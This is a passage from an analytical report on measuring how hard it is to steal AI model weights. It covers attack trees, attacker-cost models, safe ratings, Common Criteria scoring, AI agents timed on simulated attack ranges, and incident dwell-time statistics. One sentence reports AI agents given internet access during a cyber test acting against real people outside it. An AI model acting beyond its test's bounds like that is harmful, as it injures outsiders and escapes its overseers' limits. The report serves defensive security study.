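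This captures more of the defender's work. But while a tester can time a real attack on a safe, Leversage and Byres calculate the time from inputs that, as Iannacone and Bridges point out, nobody has a validated way to estimate. Later versions described in *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) take some of the inputs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. These scores are easy to obtain, but Allodi and Massacci found that the scores alone are a poor guide to what to patch.

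### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree shows how smaller steps combine to reach an attacker's goal. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal the notebook that contains it, or intercept the victim's transactions and break their weak encryption. An OR gate joins alternatives, and an AND gate joins steps that must all succeed. Costs add up at an AND gate, while at an OR gate the attacker chooses the cheapest option.

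The following tree for a theft of model weights uses invented costs. An OR gate joins the three routes, and an AND gate joins the steps within each route.

| Route | Steps and costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | Zero-day in an employee's web browser, $500,000; administrator's password, $50,000; copying the weights out, $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Stolen login | Employee's password, $10,000; defeating MFA, $190,000; administrator's password, $50,000; copying the weights out, $50,000 | $300,000 |
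| Bribe | Payment to an employee with access to the weights, $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The system's value is the cost of its cheapest route, here $300,000. If the company buys better login keys that raise the cost of defeating MFA to $700,000, the stolen-login route will cost $810,000. But the system's value will rise only to $600,000, because the attacker will switch to the browser flaw.

Now suppose a supplier holds a forgotten copy of the weights, and an attacker can reach it for $40,000 with a leaked password. The true cost of stealing the weights was $40,000 all along, and the money spent on login keys did not change it. Such a gap is plausible, because the 38 routes in the report by RAND (2024) include less secure copies of sensitive data and login details left exposed.

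The calculation can be hard even when the tree is complete. An attacker needs to perform a step only once even if it serves several branches, but adding up costs from the bottom of the tree can count it twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack in such trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also offer algorithms that are usually fast enough.

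An attack graph shows the machines in a network and the connections between them. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an example network of seven machines with three paths to a database. Two of the paths pass through three machines each, so they score the same on a metric that counts machines, but their total attack costs are 17.2 and 18.9.

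The sums are only as reliable as the attack costs they add up, and those costs look like placeholders. Enoch and colleagues also give each machine a probability that an attack on it succeeds, and ranking the machines by that probability gives exactly the same order as ranking them by attack cost. The machine that is easiest to break into therefore has the highest attack cost, when one would expect roughly the reverse.

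### Counting unknown flaws

One way to avoid guessing prices is to count how many different zero-days an attacker would need. Pendleton and colleagues include this measure, called *k*-zero-day safety, in their survey. The value *k* is the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws on any route to the target. An attacker with no zero-days can compromise a network with *k* = 0.

In the example tree, *k* is 0 because the stolen-login route needs no zero-day. If the company closed that route and the bribery route, only the browser flaw would remain and *k* would be 1. The company could raise *k* to 2 by putting the weights behind a separate gateway that takes another zero-day to pass. But if the gateway and the browser share a flawed software component, one zero-day might open both, leaving *k* at 1.

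Using independent layers of protection improves a developer's score under this count, but not under McQueen and colleagues' model. However, the count treats every zero-day as equally hard to get. RAND lists "direct access to zero-days at scale" as a capability an attacker might have. Needing three zero-days instead of one may stop a criminal group but barely slow an attacker that keeps a stock of them.

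### Strength in bits

Cryptographers have the most precise measure of attacker effort. An encryption method has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations. At 128 bits, an attacker who could perform a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years to carry out that attack. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and it does not require surveys of hackers or price data.

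Schechter notes that cryptographers work out an adversary's costs by assuming the cheapest current tools and the best known techniques, so the estimate depends on which techniques are known. If someone discovered a method that needed only 2⁶⁴ operations to break the same encryption, the 11 trillion years would shrink to 18 seconds, although the encryption had not changed.

Something similar happened to SIKE, a method for exchanging encryption keys that was meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers intended the smallest version to be about as hard to break as encryption with a 128-bit key, and NIST was considering SIKE as a future standard. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

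This happened in the area of security with the best theory, where experts publish their designs and spend years trying to break them. A company's network gets far less scrutiny, so its calculated strength deserves less confidence. Bits also measure the difficulty of only one step of an attack. A thief who steals the key to an encrypted copy of the weights doesn't need to break the encryption.

### Why prices overstate a state's cost

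Cost estimates based on attack trees or market prices assume that the attacker pays for each tool. RAND objects that states often own the tools already. It gives the example of an exploit that allows remote control of the Chrome browser, which it estimates costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state with standing teams and infrastructure can reuse the exploit many times, so its marginal cost, the extra cost of attacking one more target, is much lower.

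Suppose the company in the example tree has deleted the supplier's copy but has not yet bought the login keys. A state that already owns the browser exploit might spend $20,000 on staff time to use it again.

| Route | Attacker who buys every tool | State that owns the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Stolen login | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Bribe | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
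| Cheapest route | $300,000 | $120,000 |

The state's cheapest route differs from the buyer's and costs less than half as much. The new login keys would raise the buyer's cost from $300,000 to $600,000 but leave the state's at $120,000. A developer that relied on market prices would wrongly think it had doubled its protection.

Using an exploit has a hidden cost, because the defender may discover it and the software's maker may then fix the flaw. Donnelly's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a model by Axelrod and a co-author of when an attacker should use a stockpiled flaw. A defender can also use the model to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker would risk using one. If each use carries a 10% chance of exposure and a replacement costs $500,000, the expected loss is $50,000, which brings the state's cost to $170,000. That cost might deter an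 attack on an unimportant target, but frontier model weights are the kind of target for which a state would save such an exploit.

The full price would not be much of an obstacle either. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, enough for 7,400 exploits at $500,000 each. It also cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A state that could not build such a model would save a great deal by stealing it, even after paying full price for an exploit.

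Cost measures are more informative about criminals, who have to make a profit. Schechter suggests that a system which costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. A criminal who could sell stolen weights for $200,000 would not spend $300,000 to get them.

Criminals can reuse tools too, as Schechter acknowledges in a footnote. If the login keys are in place and a gang spreads the $500,000 exploit over ten thefts, the browser route costs it $150,000 per theft, and the weights become worth stealing. The comparison also fails for people who break in out of revenge or curiosity, which Littlewood and colleagues mention as motives. So a cost figure can help show that a system is a poor target for profit-seeking criminals, but only if it allows for reuse and somebody can estimate what the weights would sell for, which could be a very high price if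 the buyer is a state.

### Attempts at validation

The models would be more useful if someone had checked them against real attacks. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel looked for such checks in work from the years that produced Littlewood and colleagues' proposal and the main time-to-compromise models. The review attributed the unclear validity of most methods to a lack of testing against data, and found that many assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support in security. One such assumption is the constant chance of success, which was borrowed from reliability engineering.

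In a reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack proposed testing a narrower claim, such as that measurement can make breaches of confidentiality less bad. Support for that claim would be enough to justify using a cost model to choose between two defences, but not for certifying a defence, which requires stating how strong it is. A reader named Russell pointed out below the post that Verendel did not reject measurement in principle. Another reader, Cormac, predicted that a repeat of the review in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion.

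The prediction has held up fairly well. In their 2019 survey, Iannacone and Bridges found that researchers rarely even tested how much their results changed when the inputs did. In 2018, Zieger and colleagues had corrected mathematical errors in McQueen and colleagues' model, including an error in the number of flaws an attacker must try before one works, in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*. In 2022, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated the inputs for industrial systems. The free toolkit that had supplied 50 easy exploits in 2005 now held 2,142 exploits of all kinds. They tested their version by comparing its estimates with earlier research results, which is a weaker test than timing attackers.

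Incident records have not supplied the missing data on time to compromise. Farhang and Grossklags examined a public database of security incidents that has a field for it. Wherever the field was filled in, it repeated the date of the incident, so it did not show how long the attack took.

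## Experiments that time or price attacks

The models of attacker cost and time to compromise lack measured inputs. One way to supply them is to time people as they attack a real system, as a testing laboratory does to rate safes.

### Burglary ratings for safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organisation, gives a safe its TL-15 rating if two skilled testers fail to break in within 15 minutes. The testers may use only certain kinds of tools, including high-speed drills up to half an inch in diameter, grinding points and devices that apply pressure, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches. A round hole of that area is about 2¾ inches wide, too small for most people's hands.

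The 15 minutes are net working time, so the clock stops whenever the testers take the tool off the safe. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the testers also work from the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart before the test. A burglar who has to change drill bits, rest and listen for footsteps will probably need longer with the same tools. For the TL-30 rating, the working time is 30 minutes and the testers can also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels.

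In UL's (2009) list of classes, the TL-15 and TL-30 labels cover attacks on the door and front face only. Only classes ending in X6 also cover the rest of the body, and only the top class, TXTL-60X6, covers explosives. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes TL-15 as "a limited degree of protection" against common hand tools. A TL-15 safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, presumably because a thief who can carry it away has unlimited time to open it.

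The label also covers only the delay, so whether a TL-15 safe is good enough depends on how soon an alarm brings the police.

The rating works because the safe in the shop is built like the one tested in the laboratory. The test also uses a limited, public set of tool types, so the buyer knows what kind of burglar the 15 minutes refer to. A company's network is not a copy of one that has been tested, and its attackers are not limited to a public set of tools.

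### Students attack a university network

Littlewood and Brocklehurst, who had proposed measuring security by attacker effort, joined two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to see whether data on that effort could be collected. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on 22 Unix workstations that shared one file server. Other people kept using the system during the experiment, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it.

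The researchers wanted about 10 to 15 attackers and recruited final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. They chose students of similar skill because it was hard to combine skill and working hours in a single measure of effort. Each student had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The usual administrator ran the system and seldom looked for intruders. An experimenter monitored the attacks, and the students reported what they did and why. Rules protected the system's other users, so the students could not try everything a real intruder might.

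Jonsson and Olovsson's *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes early breaches to luck. In the standard attack phase, breaches are considerably more likely. In the innovative phase, attackers must find new methods and again seldom succeed.

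Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of success were constant. Littlewood and colleagues had doubted that a constant chance was realistic, but this result is some evidence that it can be, at least for part of an attack.

But the result covers the phase that is least informative about model weights. If a developer has closed the well-known routes, attackers are forced into the innovative phase, where breaches are rare, so there are few breach times to analyse.

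Hannes Holm's 2014 paper, *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analyzed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution fit the intrusion times poorly. A lognormal distribution fit the times between intrusions better, and a Pareto distribution, which allows for many short times and a few extremely long ones, fit the time to the first intrusion better. Computers that had already suffered an intrusion also tended to suffer the next one sooner.

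The two studies disagree about the distribution, but they measured different things. Jonsson and Olovsson studied the work of similar attackers on one system, while Holm studied calendar time across computers that may have differed greatly in exposure. Mixing such computers can produce Holm's pattern even if each one follows an exponential distribution.

Suppose half of a company's computers last 10 days on average before an intrusion and the other half last 1,000 days, for an overall average of 505. An analyst who fitted a single exponential distribution to that average would expect intruders to reach 2% of the computers within 10 days, but the true figure is 32%. An average time to compromise can therefore badly understate the risk to the weakest computers, which thieves look for.

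### Scoring attack potential under the Common Criteria

Timing every attack on a product is impractical, so some certification schemes combine tests with scoring. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators look for ways to attack the product and score the "attack potential" each attack would require. The 2017 edition of the evaluators' manual assigns points for five factors, which the table applies to an invented attack on an encrypted storage device.

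| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely held secrets) | Restricted design documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built tool) | Specialised | 4 |
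| Total | 0 to 57 | | 21 |

An attack with a total score of 20 to 24 requires "High" attack potential. If no easier attack works, the device is rated resistant to attackers of "Moderate" potential, the grade below. It gets the best rating, resistance to "High" potential, only if every workable attack scores at least 25.

This scheme defines the attacker, as a valid security metric must. But the points are a convention, and no experiment has shown that two attacks scoring 21 are equally likely. The scale also stops distinguishing between attacks at the level states can mount. A team with several kinds of expert that works for more than six months already scores 27, even with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. Such an attack could succeed against a product with the best available result without contradicting its certificate.

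### AI agents as measuring instruments

Human testers are expensive, and they remember a system they have already attacked. AI agents, which are models that plan their own steps and operate software tools, avoid some of these problems. Researchers can run the same model against the same network ten times, with no memory of earlier runs, and read the cost of each run from the bill. They can also run it against two different networks, which meets Pendleton and colleagues' condition that the same attackers be used on both systems in a comparison.

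The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In one called The Last Ones, an agent must copy sensitive data out of a protected company database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the task into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

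In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

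AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger protection than The Last Ones and contains no deliberately planted route in. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and the count of 12 runs comes from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

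| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not reported |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none |
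| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These are probably the clearest published attacker costs for a whole network, but they exclude the cost of developing the model, and the test left out much of what a real defender does. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff watched the network. A standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz also notes that the network was small and had no real users, cloud services or old systems. Some of those omissions may have made the attack harder, since users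 and old systems give intruders more to exploit.

Attacker cost is the price per success, so the price per run understates it when some runs fail. A run of The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process, cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. If 3 of 10 runs succeed at $85 each, the cost per success is about $283. With only ten runs, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from $130 to about $1,270. If no run succeeds, the attacker cost can't be calculated.

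Other tests measure single skills. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult AISI task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

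Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had become much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations may have just searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. We therefore can't infer much about attacker cost from the number of flaws found unless we also know what the search cost.

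Later models have also improved on tests with real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the FrontierCyber challenges, which include finding zero-days. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI attacker.

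### How quickly a measured score ages

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at 39% of its predecessor's median cost and in 36% of the time. OpenAI had released the predecessor on September 4, less than three months before AISI published both results. Someone measuring the network's strength with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successful attack.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. With a small token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

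AISI does not treat the curve as a forecast, and the data behind it are limited. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of such a model's ability.

Other benchmarks are reaching the same limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser component, among the tests on which models could still improve. Alex Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for the previous OpenAI model.

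Attack-potential scores also go out of date. The hypothetical attack on the storage device scored 21, with 10 of those points given because it took an expert three weeks. If an AI agent let a layman carry it out in a day, those 10 points would fall to zero and the total to 11. The device would then resist only "Basic" attackers, two grades lower, although nobody had changed it. A certificate based on such a score would need an expiry date, or a rule that evaluators repeat the scoring when attackers' tools improve.

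After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly concluded that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. Safeguards on commercial models may delay misuse, but The Decoder reports that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, so the delay may be short.

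### The limits of timed trials

A successful trial sets an upper limit on the attacker's cost, at least for the network as tested. If an agent breaks in for $168, an attacker with the same model and starting position needs to spend no more than about that much. A failed trial is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have lacked time, tools or ideas.

Suppose a regulator will certify a system only if it has an 85% chance of withstanding a given attacker, the example Osborn uses for nuclear sites. In the simplest case, where every day of effort is equally likely to succeed, testers as skilled as the attacker would have to fail for about 18 times the attacker's effort to establish this with 95% confidence. For an attacker who spends 1,000 person-days, that is about 18,400 person-days without a success, or about 74 people working for a year. The system would have to stay the same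 throughout, and the result would not cover a more skilled attacker.

Trials can also leave out the defender. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to respond. These trials therefore measure time to compromise, but not whether a defender would have detected and stopped the attack first. A developer that reliably stopped intruders within five hours would have beaten even the fastest Zero Energy run, provided the agent could not have worked faster or more quietly. The security company Alias Robotics reports that attackers' success on its own ranges fell from 100% to between 0 and 55% once it added AI defenders. The company sells such systems, and the wide spread of results suggests they depend heavily on the set-up.

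Testers also have to obey rules that criminals and spies ignore. AISI once gave agents internet access during a cyber test, to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These are sensible, but they may make an attack look more expensive than it would be for someone without them. Human red teams face similar limits, since they cannot threaten an employee's family or spend two years getting a spy hired. A state attacker can do both, and prices measured on a simulated network don't account for these methods.

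## Incident records: dwell time, breakout time and detection latency

Timed trials mostly leave out the staff who are supposed to notice an attack. Companies that investigate real break-ins record how long their clients took to notice them, and several publish yearly summaries. These summaries are the usual source for the detection latency figure in the time inequality.

### What the companies count

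The longest series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measures dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present, and the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The figure is based on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations into targeted attacks that year, so the victims are largely organisations that called Mandiant in.

Dwell time starts at the earliest malicious activity for which investigators find evidence, which the trade news site SecurityWeek calls the "assumed initial intrusion". It ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, whether by detecting it or by being told by someone else.

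| How the victim found out | Share of cases in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | about 25 days |
| The attackers, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

Dwell time therefore reflects the victim's own detection latency in only about half of the cases. In the others, someone else revealed the intrusion, and the victim might have taken far longer to detect it alone.

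Mandiant describes the 25 days as a large increase from 11 days in 2024, but the 11 days probably combines cases reported by outside bodies with cases revealed by the attackers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate 2024 medians of 26 days for outside bodies and 5 days for attackers. If the 11 days does combine the two groups, outside bodies were no slower in 2025 than in 2024.

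Breakout time comes from CrowdStrike, which sells security software and looks for intruders in the data that software collects from customers' systems. CrowdStrike (2026) measures it from initial access. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives earlier averages of 98 minutes for 2021 and 48 for 2024. CrowdStrike calls the change from 2024 to 2025 a 65% increase in speed, which is a 40% reduction in time.

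Breakout time measures only the attacker's speed, and some attacks have no breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone, takes over their accounts and starts stealing data from online services in under five minutes. The group never needs to move to a second machine, so the average breakout time cannot include its thefts.

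Mandiant also times the hand-off, when the group that broke in passes its access to another group. The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They are often this fast because they are automated. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that the first group may install the second group's malware directly instead of advertising the access on a criminal forum. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, so a defender had over an hour to act, far longer than the 22-second median.

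### Dwell time since 2011

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Share of victims who detected the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
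| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Mandiant's median dwell time fell by about 97% in fourteen years. Better detection by victims probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the share of intrusions they found themselves rose at first but was lower in 2025 than in 2017, when the median was 101 days. The share of intrusions in Mandiant's records that lasted more than six months fell from about 32% in 2018 to about 12% in 2025. This suggests that defenders probably have improved, but the median alone doesn't show by how much.

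Shorter dwell times have not clearly meant less harm. SecurityWeek notes that successful ransomware attacks rose rapidly in the same years that median dwell time fell, and says there is no consistent correlation between dwell time and the effect of a breach. This makes dwell time a weak predictor of harm, although companies often use it as a sign of good security.

The overall median also hides large differences between attackers. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get jobs and earn money for the regime. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies lasting remote access, went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to the shorter executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

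### How ransomware moves the median

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and then demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. In 2025, the attackers informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, after a median of five days. That median reflects the attackers' schedule more than the victims' ability to detect them.

A change in the share of ransomware attacks can shift the median even if defenders remain equally good at detection. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, some are ransomware attacks that come to light within a few days. Defenders have to detect the rest, with a constant daily chance of finding each one, and they find half of them within 72 days. The overall median is the time by which 50 of the 100 have come to light.

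With 14 ransomware cases, that point arrives when defenders have found 36 of the other 86, which takes 56 days. With 25 ransomware cases, they need to find only 25 of the other 75, which takes 42 days. In general,

median = 72 × log₂[2(1 − *s*)]

where *s* is the ransomware share. The formula works as long as the result is longer than the few days that ransomware takes to appear.

| Ransomware share | Median for other intrusions | Overall median |
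|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 days | 72 days |
| 14% | 72 days | 56 days |
| 25% | 72 days | 42 days |
| 40% | 72 days | 19 days |

Once ransomware makes up more than half of the cases, the overall median depends on ransomware alone, so it would not change even if defenders stopped looking for spies.

The shares of 14% and 25% are Mandiant's real figures for 2019 and 2020, as reported in Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. Mandiant's median fell from 56 to 24 days between those years. In the example, the extra ransomware accounts for 14 of the 32 days. The rest has to come from shorter dwell times in other intrusions, whose median was 45 days in 2020 according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*. Replacing 72 with 45 in the formula gives an overall median of 26 days, close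 to the real 24. The formula's constant daily chance is a simplification, but the result suggests that the median fell both because ransomware made up a larger share of intrusions and because other intrusions had shorter dwell times.

Regional figures also suggest that ransomware lowered the median dwell time. In the Americas, where ransomware made up more than 27% of cases in 2020, the median dropped from 60 days to 17, according to SecurityWeek. In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases became less common, the median rose from 54 days to 76. Mandiant said ransomware had "undoubtedly" lowered the median.

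The recent rise in dwell time, from 11 to 14 days, may partly reflect a shift in the mix of intrusions back toward longer ones. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Victims who detected intrusions themselves took 9 days, one day less than in 2024.

Some of the samples may also be small. Mandiant sorts the 2025 ransomware cases by dwell time into groups of 48.1%, 29.6%, 18.5% and 3.7%, which is what 13, 8, 5 and 1 cases out of 27 would give. If the sample was that small, a change of a day or two in the median ransomware dwell time means very little.

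### Which intrusions enter the records

Security companies report quite different median dwell times for the same year. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) collects several medians for 2024. Mandiant's was 11 days, the median from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, was 7 days, and Sophos's was 2 days.

Sophos's median of 2 days combines two kinds of client. Some called its incident-response team after finding trouble, and their median was 7 days. Others already paid Sophos to monitor their networks, and their medians were 3 days for ransomware and 1 day for everything else. If Sophos sold more monitoring contracts, its combined median could fall even if no client detected anything faster. *The 2023 Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (Shier and Gunn, 2023), an earlier Sophos report, drew on the incident-response team's cases, so comparing it with the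 combined figure would exaggerate any improvement.

All of these records leave out intrusions that nobody has detected. Suppose 100 spies break into companies and victims catch 40 of them, after a median of 122 days. The published median would be 122 days, even though the other 60 were never caught. Nobody knows what proportion of real intrusions go undetected, and that proportion matters most for the stealthiest attackers.

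The records also miss intrusions that are stopped quickly. A company that stops an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire investigators, so the case never enters Mandiant's median. Omitting these cases makes defenders look slower than they are, while omitting undetected spies makes them look faster. The two errors may not cancel out, and their net effect probably differs between crime and espionage.

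Even for a known intrusion, the start date may be wrong. Many organisations keep logs of activity on their systems for only 90 days, less than a quarter of the length of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. If the oldest surviving log were the only evidence of when it began, a 393-day intrusion would be recorded as lasting 90 days. Intruders also delete logs and change the dates on files. Those using BRICKSTORM install it on network appliances that cannot run the usual detection software, so there may be little evidence to find.

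Publishers sometimes change which intrusions they count or how long a period they cover. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report used to cover only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, and the 2026 edition added automated attacks. Mandiant's figure for 2021 covered 15 months, from October 2020 to December 2021 (Google Cloud, 2022).

Mandiant, CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks all sell services that detect intruders or respond to them. In the press release that reports its 29-minute average, CrowdStrike (2026) tells security teams that they must be faster than their attackers and offers a free trial of its product. The figures may still be accurate, but the companies choose which ones to put in the headline, and outsiders cannot recalculate them without the confidential case files.

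### The time inequality for criminals and spies

Dwell time roughly approximates detection latency in the inequality, but incident records rarely show how long an intruder needed to reach the goal. Red-team times can substitute for this missing figure. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports that Mandiant's own red teams took five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives.

In 2025, 58.5% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated went undetected for more than a week. An intruder as fast as those red teams would usually have finished before detection, so even an instant response would have come too late. AI agents may need even less time, judging by the 15.4-hour median on AISI's undefended Zero Energy range.

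Breakout time sets a tighter deadline for a defender who wants to confine an intruder to one machine. Against the average criminal, detection and response together must take less than 29 minutes. Schwartau's imaginary network needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds, which meets that deadline, but some intruders are faster than average. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, about 27% of intruders would reach a second machine before Schwartau's defenders had finished responding.

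A developer that misses this deadline has not yet lost its weights, because the intruder still has to find them and copy them out. But the developer may have little time left to stop that. CrowdStrike reports one intrusion in which the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

Spies are very hard to detect before they finish copying a model's weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the intruder starts copying on the first day. For the copying to last 122 days, an egress limit would have to keep the transfer below about 95 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. For it to last 393 days, the limit would have to be about 29 kilobytes a second. Even the lower limit would leave no time to respond, and detections that took longer than average would still come too late.

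Many spies stay for months because they want to keep reading a victim's communications, so long dwell times do not show that espionage is slow work. Someone stealing weights can leave after making one copy. Dwell time describes such a theft poorly, because the victim may remain unaware for another year after the attacker leaves.

### Measuring one organisation's detection latency

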